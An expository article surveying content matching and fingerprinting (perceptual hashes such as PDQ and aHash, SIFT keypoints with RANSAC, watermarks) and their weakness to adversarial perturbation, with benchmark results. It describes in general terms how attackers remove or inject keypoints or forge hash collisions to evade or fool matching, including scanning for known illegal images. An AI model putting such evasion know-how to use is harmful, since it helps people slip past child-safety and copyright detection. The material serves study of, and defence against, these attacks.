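# Robustness of content matching and fingerprinting to adversarial perturbation

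## What a match against a stored record shows

Content matching is the automated comparison of an image, recording or video with items already on file, to decide whether it matches one of them. Social networks use it to find known illegal images among uploads, rights holders use it to trace unauthorised copies, and provenance services use it to recover a file's signed history when the file has lost it. Developers built most of these methods to withstand routine changes such as recompression or resizing. An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is a small change chosen for its effect on the algorithm, either to prevent a match or to cause a false one. Many matching methods fail against perturbations that no viewer would notice.

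### The common scheme

The query is the item being examined. A reference is a stored item, or data derived from it, and the registry is the collection of references that the system searches. The system computes a compact representation of the query and compares it with each reference to get a distance or similarity score. It reports a match if the best score passes the threshold, which the operator set beforehand.

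Twenning, Baier and Göbel (2023), in *Using Perceptual Hashing for Targeted Content Scanning*, describe the first step for images as a function H that takes a picture's height, width and colour values and returns a string of k bits, where k is the same for every picture. The usual comparison is the Hamming distance, which is the number of positions at which two strings differ. The codes 10110010 and 10010011 differ at the third and eighth positions, so their distance is 2. An operator who accepts distances up to 2 gets a match from this pair and one who accepts distances only up to 1 does not, so a report of a match is incomplete without the threshold.

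A scanning service often gets its references from an outside body, such as a child-safety organisation that shares codes but not the pictures. Twenning and colleagues point out that the service then cannot check what the references depict, so it has to trust whoever compiled the list.

Exact matching works the same way but uses a different function. A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits, and changing a single pixel produces an unrelated code, with about half the bits different. Two files with the same SHA-256 value are, for practical purposes, identical byte for byte. No perceptual method supports a conclusion that strong. However, an exact match fails once a messaging service recompresses the picture, even if nobody could tell the two versions apart.

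The Microsoft technical report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) calls the exact kind hard hashing and the tolerant kind soft hashing. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body, makes a similar distinction in its specification for signed provenance records, called manifests. A hard binding ties the manifest cryptographically to the file. A soft binding is a watermark or fingerprint used to find the manifest after a platform has stripped it from the file. The specification forbids using a soft binding as a hard one.

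### Keypoints, fingerprints and watermarks

A keypoint is a small, distinctive region of an image, such as the corner of a window, stored with its position, scale, direction and a numerical description. The matching program looks for regions in the query with similar descriptions and checks whether their positions fit the reference after one consistent shift, turn or stretch. The registry must hold either the keypoints of every reference or the reference images, so that the program can compute the keypoints when needed. Nobody has to alter the content before release. Because each keypoint covers only a small area, the method can recognise a fragment of one picture pasted into another.

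A fingerprint is any code computed from content without altering it. Perceptual hashes are short binary codes designed to change little when content looks or sounds the same. Learned descriptors are lists of numbers that a neural network computes, and programs compare them by similarity. A registry needs to store only these codes, which are small. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, give sizes of 8 to 32 bytes per image for common hashes and 1.5 kilobytes for one learned descriptor. An archive can fingerprint material it published decades ago. But every query has to go through the registry, and each added reference is another chance of a wrong match.

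A watermark is an imperceptible signal that someone adds to content before release and reads back later. The bits it carries, called its payload, are commonly an identifier that points to a record. The operator keeps a list of issued payloads and a working decoder, and doesn't need a copy of the content to read the mark. The payload's size limits the number of possible identifiers. AudioSeal, an audio watermark, carries 16 bits, which allows only 65,536. A watermark cannot identify content that was released without one, and if a decoder finds no payload, the file may never have had one or may have lost it.

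### Errors, attacks and access

A false match occurs when a system reports a match between a query and a reference that do not correspond. A missed match occurs when it reports no match between two that do. Both errors occur even when no one is trying to cause them, and moving the threshold to reduce one increases the other.

Evasion is deliberately altering content to cause a missed match. According to Twenning and colleagues, the attacker needs the picture and a way to compute its code before and after the change. Forgery, also called collision, second preimage or spoofing, is altering or constructing content to cause a false match. The attacker needs a way to compute codes and at least one code from the registry, which may be hard to get if the operator guards the list. Inversion is reconstructing part of the content, perhaps as a blurred thumbnail, from its stored code. It endangers the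 people shown in the reference content, and it matters most where a service publishes its codes or sends them to users' devices.

An attacker can use forgery to incriminate a person who receives an innocent-looking picture, or to overwhelm a service with false alarms. Human reviewers can catch these false matches, but the work grows with the number of matches. They can't catch evasion, because an altered picture that produces no match never reaches them. Young and colleagues sort attacks by their effect on the public, into misattribution, removal and denial of service. They also point out that an attacker can make authentic material look synthetic as well as the reverse, which the technical terms obscure.

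An attack's success depends on how much access the attacker has to the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the full method, including the weights of any neural network, and can calculate how to change each pixel. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see the internals and may have only the system's outputs. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops an alteration using similar public models and hopes it also works on the hidden one.

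Running the comparison on users' devices brings attackers closer to white-box access, because the function ships with the device. Keeping the function on a server helps only while it stays secret. Outsiders extracted Apple's NeuralHash from its software and reconstructed it. Outsiders also did this with Microsoft's PhotoDNA after its compiled code became public, although it was available only under a non-disclosure agreement. A service that answers queries can also leak information. Young and colleagues warn of oracle attacks on public watermark decoders, in which an attacker uses the decoder's replies as a guide.

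### How large a change is

Digital images usually store brightness on a scale from 0 to 255, and each step is called a grey level. Colour images have three such values per pixel. Suppose an attacker changes the pixels of a four-pixel grey image by +2, −1, 0 and +2 levels.

The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, here 2. An L-infinity limit of 2 grey levels lets the attacker change every pixel by up to 2. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, here √(4 + 1 + 0 + 4) = 3. An L2 limit restricts the total change but lets the attacker distribute it unevenly, with a large change in one spot and none elsewhere.

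The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) is calculated from the average squared change, which in the example is 9/4 = 2.25. The PSNR is therefore 10 · log₁₀(255² / 2.25), or 44.6 decibels. Higher values mean smaller changes.

For the same change per pixel, the L2 norm is larger in a larger image. Shifting every pixel by 2 levels gives an L2 norm of 200 for a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels and 2,000 for one of 1,000 by 1,000, while the L-infinity norm stays at 2 and the PSNR at 42.1 decibels. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), which tests a protection for perceptual hashes, caps its attacks at L2 norms of 40, 90 and 180. These caps mean little without the image resolution and pixel scale, which are also needed to compare them with a budget in grey levels.

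None of these metrics measures how visible a change is. Kazempourradi and colleagues note that averages such as PSNR can miss a regular pattern that a viewer notices at once in a flat area of sky or wall. Many papers also report the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local structure and equals 1 for identical images, but it too is an average over the picture. Visibility is hardly a concern at small budgets. In Kazempourradi and colleagues' tests, attacks with a budget of 2 grey levels left a PSNR of 47.3 decibels, which corresponds to a typical change of about 1.1 levels per value.

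### Four questions that a match can seem to answer

A match is evidence that the query is a near-copy of the reference, but not about whether the query is unaltered, who made it, or whether a particular audited system produced it.

What counts as a copy has to be decided in advance. A shop may sell the same design on cases for several phone models, or the same ring with different stones, and photograph them alike. Kazempourradi and colleagues found that learned descriptors often matched recoloured or re-mounted versions of a registered photograph, while perceptual hashes rarely did. Such matches are correct for someone tracing an artwork, but wrong for someone checking whether an image is the exact asset that somebody signed.

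A match does not show that a picture is unaltered, because the fingerprint is designed to tolerate edits. The same team made 6,000 edited pictures from 500 registered images, for example by pasting in part of another photograph or replacing a label, and searched for the originals. With SSCD, a neural network trained to detect copies, 99% of the queries still matched when the edit covered 1% of the picture, and 33% did when it covered a quarter. Even a 1% edit can change a face or a price. The team concludes that a fingerprint able to find the original after an edit "is, by design, not a tamper detector". A cryptographic hash of the whole file does show whether the picture was altered, but only if nobody has re-encoded the file.

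A match cannot establish authorship by itself, because a code computed from pixels contains no claim about who made the content. At best, the match leads to a record where someone has signed a statement about the content's origin. Young and colleagues stress that a valid signature shows who signed the record and that it hasn't been changed since, but not that the content is true. They also judge fingerprinting unsuitable for "high-confidence validation", in which a checker can verify claims about origin and edits with certainty under defined conditions. According to Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice*, a summary of the report, signed provenance created in a secure environment can meet that standard, as can a watermark linked to such a record. Fingerprints still have a role in manual forensics.

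The fourth question comes up in audits. Suppose an auditor stores fingerprints of an image generator's outputs and later finds a matching picture in circulation. The picture may have come from the generator, but it may also be a saved copy that a user reposted, a nearly identical image from a second system, or a forgery aimed at the stored fingerprint. The match shows only that the picture resembles a recorded output at a given threshold. To establish where the picture came from, the auditor needs other evidence, such as a protected log or a signature made at the moment of generation. A watermark issued only to that generator would narrow the possibilities, but Young and colleagues do not count watermarks as resistant to forgery. The absence of a match shows even less, because the system may have produced images that nobody recorded, and someone may have altered a recorded output to escape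 the search.

### The soft-binding benchmark

Comparisons between methods are hard to find, since most researchers test their own method on their own images against rivals they chose. The October 2026 benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues tests watermarks and fingerprints for images, audio and video under one protocol, and the following sections refer to its results throughout.

The fingerprint part covers 35 methods: 21 for images, 6 for audio and 8 for video. The benchmark applies 79 transformations: 35 to images, 20 to audio and 24 to video. Most imitate ordinary handling, such as compression, cropping, screenshots and re-recording. The benchmark has no figures for PhotoDNA and NeuralHash, two of the best-known hashes, because they were left out for licensing reasons.

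The image registry started with 5,000 registered product photographs and 100,000 distractors, which are photographs of other products added to make the search realistic. The team removed 6,015 distractors that were near-copies, which left 98,985 references. The audio and video registries were much smaller, with 6,350 and 443 items. To set and test the thresholds, the team ran altered versions of media it had never registered, so any match was false. It set the thresholds on half of the source items and tested them on the other half. A query derived from a registered image counted as detected only if the correct original ranked first and passed the threshold.

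The watermark part tested 12 methods in 39 configurations on 85 images, 46 audio clips and 6 video clips, under routine processing only. The fingerprint part tested deliberate attacks, limited to changes of 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels, on samples of 100 images. The authors judged success by running the real method on the finished 8-bit picture. By the authors' own account, these samples are small and the attacks simple, so a method that held up may still fail against a better attack. Product photographs on white backgrounds also differ from what people upload to a social network, so the ranking of methods carries over better than the exact percentages.

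The paper is a preprint. Its authors work for Original Pictures Technologies, which develops content-provenance software, and they declare that the company developed none of the methods tested. They also disclose that Claude, an Anthropic language model, drafted the text and wrote the benchmark and analysis code, while they designed the study, supervised the measurements and reviewed the results. They have published the scripts and the per-query results, so others can recompute the figures.

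## Matching by keypoints, and how it fails

The best-known keypoint method is the Scale-Invariant Feature Transform (SIFT), which David Lowe introduced in 1999. It often finds a thousand or more keypoints in a picture. Because SIFT has no training stage and its rules are public, an auditor can more easily explain a match and an attacker can more easily prevent one.

### How SIFT finds and describes a keypoint

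SIFT makes several copies of the greyscale picture, each more blurred than the last, and subtracts neighbouring copies from each other. If L(x, y, σ) is the brightness at position (x, y) after a Gaussian blur of width σ, the difference of Gaussians is

D(x, y, σ) = L(x, y, kσ) − L(x, y, σ)

where k is a fixed step between blur widths. A spot that stands out from its surroundings gives a large positive or negative D at the blur width that suits its size. SIFT compares each value of D with its 26 neighbours, eight in the same difference image and nine in each of the two adjacent ones. A value above or below all 26 is an extremum and becomes a candidate keypoint, with σ as its scale. If someone doubles the size of the picture, the same spot has its extremum at about twice the blur width, so SIFT finds it again. This step gives the method its tolerance of changes in scale.

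Many candidates are only noise, so the contrast test discards those where the absolute value of D is below a limit. Lowe set this limit at 0.03 for brightness values between 0 and 1, or nearly 8 grey levels. Another test discards points along straight edges, because their position is uncertain.

As a result, skies, walls and other smooth areas yield few or no keypoints. This is a problem for programs that look for copy-move forgery, in which someone copies one region of a picture and pastes it elsewhere in the same picture, sometimes using the copied texture to hide an object. *Shrinking the Semantic Gap* (2022) drops the contrast limit and enlarges the image, on the reasoning that covering the forged area matters more than finding exactly the same keypoints every time. *Image Copy-Move Forgery Detection and Localization Scheme* (2024) also deliberately generates too many keypoints, then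 filters out the bad ones in later steps. An operator who lowers the limit for the same reason gets more coverage, but also more unstable keypoints and more comparisons.

Next, SIFT measures the brightness gradients around each keypoint, meaning the directions in which the picture gets lighter and how steeply, and takes the most common direction as the keypoint's orientation. It makes all later measurements relative to that orientation. If the picture turns by 30 degrees, the orientation turns with it and the measurements stay the same, which makes SIFT tolerant of rotation.

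The descriptor summarises the gradients in a patch of 16 by 16 samples around the keypoint. SIFT divides the patch into 4 by 4 cells and records how strongly the gradients in each cell point in each of eight directions, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers. Adding the same brightness to every pixel leaves the gradients unchanged. Multiplying every pixel by 1.2 multiplies all gradients by 1.2, and SIFT cancels this by scaling the vector of 128 numbers to length 1. The descriptor therefore tolerates uniform changes in lighting, though a shadow across half the patch still alters it.

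To match two pictures, the program takes each descriptor in the query and finds the two most similar descriptors in the reference. It then applies a ratio test, accepting the nearest descriptor only if its distance is well below that of the second nearest, usually less than 0.8 times as large. Distances of 0.30 and 0.60 pass because their ratio is 0.5, while the program rejects distances of 0.30 and 0.33 as ambiguous because their ratio is 0.91. The test removes many wrong matches, but it also removes correct ones on repeated patterns, such as a row of identical windows.

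### Counting the matches that agree

Some of the surviving matches are still wrong, and random sample consensus (RANSAC) uses geometry to filter them out. It picks four matches at random and computes the one transformation, called a homography, that fits all four. A homography describes how a flat picture changes when someone shifts, turns, resizes or tilts it. RANSAC then counts how many of the other matches fit this homography to within a few pixels. After many trials, it keeps the homography that fits the most matches, and those matches are called inliers.

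Estimating a homography requires at least four matches because the homography has eight unknowns and each match supplies two equations. A method that relies on this estimate therefore cannot detect a region with fewer than four correct matches. *An Effective Image Copy-Move Forgery Detection Using Entropy Information* (2023) designs its keypoint detection around this minimum and aims to find at least four keypoints in each small block of the picture.

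The number of trials depends on the share w of matches that are right. Four random matches are all right with probability w⁴, so the chance that N trials never draw four right ones is (1 − w⁴)^N. For a probability p of drawing at least one clean sample,

N = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − w⁴).

With p = 0.99 and half the matches right, w⁴ is 0.0625 and N is 71.4, so 72 trials are enough. If only a fifth of the matches are right, w⁴ drops to 0.0016 and the program needs 2,876 trials. A modern computer can run either number of trials, but a program that stops after a few hundred will often miss the correct transformation in the second case.

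RANSAC returns a best transformation for any two pictures, including unrelated ones. A homography fits almost any four matches exactly, so four inliers prove nothing. The operator has to choose a minimum number of inliers, which is the threshold of a keypoint method. A report of a keypoint match should give the inlier count and this minimum, and ideally where the inliers lie, since thirty inliers on a shared logo are evidence only that both pictures contain the logo.

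### Faster and learned alternatives

ORB follows the same plan but is faster. It detects corners by comparing a pixel with a ring of pixels around it. Its descriptor is a string of 256 bits, each recording which of two nearby points is brighter. Programs compare these strings by Hamming distance, which takes much less computation than comparing 128 numbers.

DISK replaces the hand-written rules with a neural network trained to pick and describe keypoints that lead to correct matches. LightGlue, a second network, does the matching. It takes the positions and descriptors of the keypoints in both pictures and predicts which keypoints belong together, so it can use the arrangement of the whole set, while the ratio test judges each keypoint alone. RANSAC usually still follows. Kazempourradi and colleagues used DISK with LightGlue, and separately SIFT, to align edited pictures with their originals.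 DISK with LightGlue succeeded slightly more often, as the last part of this section describes.

### Where an attacker can act

The contrast test is the first weakness an attacker can exploit. A keypoint whose D value is just above the limit disappears if a small change to the surrounding pixels pushes that value below the limit. Removing strong keypoints takes larger changes, which are easier to see.

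An attacker can also add keypoints. A small blob or corner with enough contrast creates a new extremum, and its descriptor may resemble one in the reference. The resulting false matches lower the proportion of correct ones. If enough of them fit the same wrong transformation, the matcher can choose it over the right one.

Orientation is the third weak point. In some patches two gradient directions are almost equally common, and a slight change makes the weaker one dominant. SIFT then measures all 128 numbers in the descriptor from a different starting direction. The keypoint stays in place and the patch looks the same to a viewer, but the descriptor no longer resembles the stored one.

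Losing a single keypoint matters little because RANSAC needs only a minority of matches to be right. Suppose a copy and its reference share 100 matches, 50 of them right, and the operator requires 12 inliers. An attacker who removes 30 right matches and adds 30 wrong ones leaves 20 right out of 100. RANSAC then needs 2,876 trials instead of 72, but a program that runs them all still finds 20 inliers and reports a match. To escape detection, the attacker has to destroy at least 39 of the 50 right matches, and destroying each one does some visible damage to the copy.

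### Attacks on image retrieval systems

Early research on such attacks reached conflicting conclusions, partly for this reason. In 2009 Hsu and colleagues showed that changes designed against SIFT could disrupt keypoint detection, and warned that this threatened image authentication and the detection of pirated copies. In *Understanding the Security and Robustness of SIFT* (2010), Do, Kijak and colleagues tried these attacks on a working retrieval system with a large image collection, and the attacks did not break it. Disrupting the detector is easier than making a large search miss its target, because the search can succeed on the keypoints that remain.

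The same team then designed stronger attacks. In *Deluding Image Recognition in SIFT-based CBIR Systems* (CBIR is content-based image retrieval), the attacks that hid a picture removed keypoints and created new ones at the same time. Removal alone left enough keypoints for the system to find the picture. *Enlarging hacker's toolbox* (2012) added an attack on keypoint orientations.

Two related papers looked beyond SIFT to whole systems. *Challenging the Security of CBIR Systems* examined the usual components of anti-piracy systems and concluded that an attacker who studied them could make such systems "useless in practice". *Security-Oriented Picture-In-Picture Visual Modifications* studied copies placed inside another picture, which are hard for retrieval systems to detect even when nobody has designed them to evade detection. It replaced the generic insertions of earlier benchmarks with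 ones that exploited details of the system under attack.

These results come from older retrieval systems, and an operator cannot apply them to a current one. The distinction between robustness to ordinary changes and resistance to deliberate attack still applies. A benchmark of crops, rescaling and compression measures robustness, since nobody chose those changes with the matching program in mind. It does not estimate how well the program performs against someone who knows how it works.

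### Removal and injection in forensics

Forensic researchers studied the same weakness in copy-move detectors, which search for SIFT matches between two parts of one picture. A forger who breaks those matches can hide the copying. Amerini, Barni and colleagues (2012) presented such an attack, which begins by sorting the keypoints into classes. Later work replaced the patch around a keypoint with a similar-looking one that had a different dominant orientation.

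The forger here has an easier task than someone hiding from a large registry, because a copied region may be small and contain few keypoints, and the forger only needs to break the matches on one of the two regions.

Removing keypoints can leave traces. *Where to be wary* (2016), a study of whether shared photographs reveal where people took them, considered keypoint removal and injection as a privacy tool, but noted that both can add distortion and artefacts to the picture. A detailed area with almost no keypoints is also suspicious, because brick, foliage and printed text normally produce many. A forger can fill the gap with new keypoints, but this changes the picture further, and the new keypoints may be visible or differ from natural ones in contrast and spacing.

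Smooth areas have few keypoints anyway, so a checker using this sign should compare the number of keypoints with the amount of texture in the same area. Heavy blurring or compression also removes weak keypoints, so a shortage justifies closer inspection but does not prove an attack.

### Gradient attacks on SIFT and learned keypoints

Most attacks on neural networks use gradients, which measure how the network's output would change with each pixel. Standard SIFT programs do not provide gradients, and some of SIFT's steps are all-or-nothing choices that have no useful gradient.

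*Kornia* (Riba, Mishkin and colleagues, 2019) removed this obstacle with a software library that rebuilds classical image processing so that gradients can pass through it. The library includes the difference-of-Gaussians detector, the orientation step and the SIFT descriptor, and it replaces the hard selection of extrema with a soft version. To demonstrate it, the developers altered two images that did not match until the SIFT pipeline matched them. This single demonstration was meant to show what the library could do, and it gives no success rate. But it shows that an attacker can forge a geometric match as well as break one, so an operator should not treat inliers as proof that a match was not deliberately constructed. By 2020 the library also covered the learned descriptors HardNet and SOSNet (Riba, Shi and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey on Kornia*).

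A different kind of attack uses visible patches against learned keypoints. In *Adversarial Patch for 3D Local Feature Extractor*, Pao, Lai and Lin (2024) attacked SuperPoint, a neural network that finds and describes keypoints. They inserted two patches into photographs of the same scene from different viewpoints, positioned so that the first patch in one view resembled the second patch in the other. Keypoints on the patches then matched in the wrong places, and these false matches were consistent with the same wrong transformation.

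The team measured how often the estimated transformation put the corners of the picture within 3 pixels of their true position. Without patches the score was 0.51. A plain chessboard patch of size 64 had almost no effect (0.50), but one of size 128 lowered the score to 0.39, and one of size 256 lowered it to 0.13. Patches that the team computed from the network's weights lowered the score less than the chessboard did, unless the computation started from a chessboard. Those patches lowered the score to 0.33 at size 128.

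The same two patterns at size 128 affected SIFT less, lowering its score from 0.59 to 0.54 with the chessboard and to 0.55 with the optimised version. The team designed neither pattern against SIFT, so this is a transfer result, and patches made for SIFT might do more damage. The patches are also clearly visible, so the experiment is closer to putting a sticker on a road sign than to secretly altering a photograph. For content matching, it suggests that a strongly patterned frame or overlay can interfere with alignment even if the copied picture underneath is unchanged.

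### Is SIFT less sensitive to small perturbations?

He, Liang and colleagues (2025) are more positive about SIFT in *SIFT-Graph*, where they add SIFT keypoints to image classifiers to make them harder to fool. They claim that SIFT descriptors are less sensitive to small perturbations than raw pixels are, and express this as an inequality in which the distance between a descriptor before and after the perturbation is much smaller than the distance between the two images.

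The inequality is weaker than it looks because its two sides have different scales. SIFT descriptors of length 1 have no negative entries, so any two can be at most √2 (about 1.41) apart, even if they come from unrelated pictures. The L2 distance between two images grows with their size and can reach the thousands for a change of only 2 grey levels per pixel. The inequality would then hold even if the attack had changed the descriptor completely. A useful comparison would relate the change in the descriptor to the distance at which a match fails.

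The evidence for the claim is a citation and an illustration of SIFT keypoints under Gaussian noise. This noise is random, so SIFT's blurring averages out much of it, whereas an attacker chooses changes that add up. The claim also applies only if the keypoint stays close to its original position, so it does not cover the main attack on SIFT, which is to remove keypoints.

Their experiments test classifiers on small images under gradient attacks, and the preliminary results show improved robustness with little loss of accuracy on unaltered images. But correct classification of an altered image is weak evidence that the image would still share enough keypoints with its original to match. Testing that would require attacking SIFT itself, with a fixed limit on the change in grey levels, and counting the inliers that remain. Until then, an operator has no good reason to assume that SIFT is secure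 against small deliberate changes, even though it copes well with accidental ones.

### Keypoints as a second check

Searching a large registry by keypoints alone requires a lot of storage. A thousand SIFT descriptors at one byte per number take up 128 kilobytes, compared with 32 bytes for a typical hash. Many designs therefore use a compact fingerprint to find a candidate picture, then compare only that picture's keypoints with the query's, a step called geometric verification. This second check should catch false matches that the fingerprint lets through.

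Kazempourradi and colleagues tested this with two fingerprints: PDQ, a perceptual hash from Meta, and DINOv2-S, a general-purpose neural network whose output serves as a learned descriptor. For each query, they took the best candidate from the registry and ran SIFT with RANSAC between the query and the stored original. They accepted the match only if the fingerprint score and the number of inliers each passed a threshold. The table gives the results for altered copies of registered images and for 26,820 queries from unregistered images. The strict setting allows one false match per ten million comparisons with a reference, the loose setting allows one per ten thousand, and the 1% setting allows one unregistered query in a hundred to match.

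| Fingerprint and setting | Inliers required | Copies detected | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-S, strict | no check | 61.2% | 180 |
| DINOv2-S, 1% | 9 | 60.9% | 124 |
| DINOv2-S, 1% | 12 | 60.4% | 104 |
| DINOv2-S, 1% | 278 | 20.6% | 0 |
| DINOv2-S, loose | 12 | 79.3% | 4,390 |
| DINOv2-S, loose | 266 | 26.8% | 146 |
| PDQ, strict | no check | 49.5% | 267 |
| PDQ, 1% | 12 | 48.1% | 134 |
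| PDQ, 1% | 644 | 6.5% | 0 |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison. The team required nine inliers, the smallest number that caused no more false matches than the fingerprint alone on the calibration half of the data. At that setting, the system detected 0.609 of the copies with the second stage and 0.612 without it, so the second stage did not improve detection.

Requiring 12 inliers did reduce false matches, cutting them from 180 to 104 for DINOv2-S and by half for PDQ. For DINOv2-S, it lowered detection by less than one percentage point. A service that would rather miss a few copies than attach the wrong record to a picture could find this worthwhile.

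Near-copies prevent a larger gain. Many of the remaining false matches come from different products that share a design, so the keypoints on that design match and fit one transformation. For DINOv2-S, removing the last false match in the calibration data required a threshold of 278 inliers, which also rejected most true copies. Geometric verification can confirm that two pictures share content, but not that they are the same registered item.

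The loose setting, which required 12 inliers, raised detection to 79.3%, well above what the fingerprint reached alone, but about one unregistered query in six also matched something. That tradeoff might be better in a collection with few near-copies. The test also checked only the first-ranked candidate, so it could not detect a correct original ranked second. DINOv2-S ranked the right original first for 87.7% of the altered copies, so this design could detect at most that share.

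Ehret (2019), in *Robust Copy-Move Forgery Detection by False Alarms Control*, found a similar problem within single images. SIFT's descriptors tolerate so much variation that two separate but similar objects can match. Ehret kept SIFT's way of finding keypoints but compared the gradients in each patch individually and required all of them to be close. This helps distinguish copies from lookalikes because two real objects almost always differ slightly in lighting and surface. On a dataset built around such lookalikes, the method detected 43% of the forgeries, compared with 50.5% for an earlier method, and raised false alarms on 1% of the untouched images.

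A registry could apply the same stricter comparison after alignment to tell apart two photographs of similar objects. It would help less when a designer has pasted one digital artwork into several product pictures in a catalogue, because the pasted parts are digital copies. Ehret also notes that the stricter comparison becomes less reliable when the copy is badly degraded.

### Finding the edited area

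Alignment is more useful for finding edits. Once the program has found the transformation that links a query to its original, it can overlay the two and look for differences. Kazempourradi and colleagues tried this on the edited pictures that had shown how poorly fingerprints reveal tampering. The edits included pasted-in parts of other photographs, replaced labels, regions copied within the picture, painted-over objects and changed colours. Some of the pictures were then compressed, downscaled or slightly cropped.

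SIFT with RANSAC aligned 95.6% of the edited pictures with their originals, and DISK with LightGlue aligned 99.0%. The team then compared each aligned pair pixel by pixel and marked the areas that differed. They set the sensitivity so that the method would wrongly mark 1% of the pixels in unedited pictures that had gone through the same processing.

They scored the result with F1, which combines precision (the share of marked pixels that had been edited) and recall (the share of edited pixels that the method marked). For example, a method that marks 1,000 pixels and catches 750 of 1,000 edited ones has an F1 of 0.75. The simplest comparison, a slightly blurred difference in pixel values, did best, with an F1 of 0.75 after SIFT alignment. More elaborate measures of visual difference scored lower at the same false-alarm rate. On pictures cropped to 90% of their width and height, a combination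 of several measures scored 0.74 with LightGlue and 0.62 with SIFT, because LightGlue aligned cropped pictures more accurately.

Replaced text was the easiest edit to find, with an F1 of 0.93, followed by recolouring at 0.84. Objects that a neural network had painted over were the hardest, at 0.56, because filling in a plain background changes few pixels. Comparing PDQ codes tile by tile failed almost completely (0.04), because compression alone changed the codes of small tiles.

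False alarms matter more when the edit is small. In a picture of one million pixels, a false-alarm rate of 1% means about 10,000 wrongly marked pixels. If the real edit also covers 1% of the picture, about half of the marked pixels will be false even when the method finds the whole edit, which limits F1 to about 0.67. A reviewer should therefore check whether the marked areas form a coherent region, and should not treat the marks alone as proof of tampering.

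The F1 score of 0.75 also applies only when the program already has the right original. When the team counted an edit as missed whenever that original did not rank first, F1 fell to 0.73 with the copy-detection network SSCD, 0.69 with DINOv2-S and 0.53 with PDQ. A match threshold would lower F1 further, because large edits push many match scores below the threshold.

The fingerprint therefore has to be insensitive to the edit, so that it still matches the original, while the pixel comparison has to detect the edit. An operator who wants to do both has to keep the original pictures and protect them from alteration, because a change to a stored original would look like an edit to the query. A service that receives only hash codes from a child-safety organisation cannot do the pixel comparison.

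## Computing perceptual hashes and learned fingerprints

A fingerprint reduces a whole picture to one code, so a search needs one comparison per reference instead of the thousands needed to match keypoints. The image methods in this section all shrink the picture and then measure some property of it. Perceptual hashes usually also round each measurement to a single bit. The property measured determines which changes a method tolerates, and the rounding means a tiny change can sometimes alter the code.

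### A four-pixel average hash

The average hash (aHash) shrinks a greyscale picture to a few pixels and compares each pixel with their mean. It writes 1 for a pixel brighter than the mean and 0 for any other. Suppose the reduced picture has four pixels with the values 100, 102, 150 and 50. Their mean is 100.5, so the hash is 0110.

Brightening all four pixels by 20 levels raises the mean to 120.5 and leaves each pixel on the same side of it, so no bit changes. Multiplying all four by 1.2 doesn't change the code either. The code can change when brightening would push a pixel past the maximum value of 255. Brightening by 110 levels would turn 150 into 260, but the pixel is capped at 255, so the mean is 209.25 instead of 210.5. The first pixel, at 210, is then above the mean, and the code becomes 1110.

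A much smaller change has the same effect. Raising only the first pixel by one grey level, from 100 to 101, moves the mean to 100.75 and flips that pixel's bit. The first pixel was half a level from the mean, which is the decision boundary, while the third was 49.5 levels from it. Lowering the third pixel by three levels lowers the mean to 99.75 and also flips the first pixel's bit, so a bit can change even when the part of the picture it describes does not.

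The usual aHash has 64 bits, one for each block in an 8 by 8 grid. In a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, each block averages 16,384 pixels, so random noise mostly cancels out. But raising every pixel in a block by one level also raises the block's average by one level, and no viewer would notice the change.

The difference hash (dHash) compares neighbouring blocks, while Blockhash compares block brightness on a finer grid and produces a 256-bit hash.

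### PDQ step by step

PDQ measures broad patterns of light and dark instead of individual blocks. According to Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019), the company wrote PDQ from scratch but drew heavily on an older hash called pHash. Twenning and colleagues consider the two very similar.

PDQ first converts the colours to luminance, a single brightness value per pixel. It then reduces the picture to 64 by 64 values, with every original pixel contributing. In a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, each reduced value averages about 256 pixels, which cuts independent noise to roughly a sixteenth of its strength.

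The next step is a discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes the reduced picture as a sum of striped patterns of different widths. If f(x, y) is the brightness in column x and row y, the coefficient for horizontal frequency u and vertical frequency v is, apart from a constant factor,

F(u, v) = Σₓ Σᵧ f(x, y) · cos[π(2x + 1)u / 128] · cos[π(2y + 1)v / 128].

With u = 1 and v = 0, the cosine pattern falls from positive at the left edge to negative at the right, so the coefficient is large and positive if the left half of the picture is brighter than the right. Higher frequencies give narrower stripes. PDQ keeps a block of 16 by 16 low-frequency coefficients and discards the fine detail, which contributes less to what a viewer recognises.

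Finally, PDQ finds the median of these 256 coefficients and writes 1 for each coefficient above it and 0 for the rest. About half the bits in every code are therefore 1. Multiplying the picture's brightness by a constant scales the coefficients and their median equally, so the code stays the same. Adding a constant affects only the coefficient for frequency zero in both directions, which can account for at most one bit. PDQ compares two codes by their Hamming distance, which ranges from 0 to 256.

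A blank wall or a black video frame has coefficients that are all close to the median, so noise determines many of the bits. PDQ therefore also returns a quality score, which is higher for pictures with more detail. An operator can use this score to exclude pictures that are too uniform to hash reliably.

pHash follows the same plan with fewer frequencies and usually 64 bits. The image code of the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an open standard published as ISO 24138, is also a DCT hash. It first trims uniform borders and then reduces the picture to 32 by 32 values. The standard length is 64 bits, and there is a 256-bit version.

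### How many bits an ordinary change flips

In *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, McKeown and Buchanan (2022) altered 250,000 photographs from Flickr and compared each result with its original. The table shows the average percentage of hash bits that changed. The last row gives the average distance between randomly paired photographs, which is ideally 50%.

| Change | Blockhash | pHash | PDQ | NeuralHash |
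|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 30 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Enlarged to 150% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 0.4 |
| Small logo and text in a corner | 5.0 | 12.3 | 10.3 | 5.5 |
| 5% cropped from each edge | 16.7 | 16.9 | 32.6 | 6.1 |
| Black border of 30 pixels | 27.8 | 26.6 | 39.5 | 7.6 |
| Mirrored | 44.5 | 49.0 | 49.8 | 28.2 |
| Unrelated photographs | 49.2 | 49.0 | 50.0 | 49.7 |

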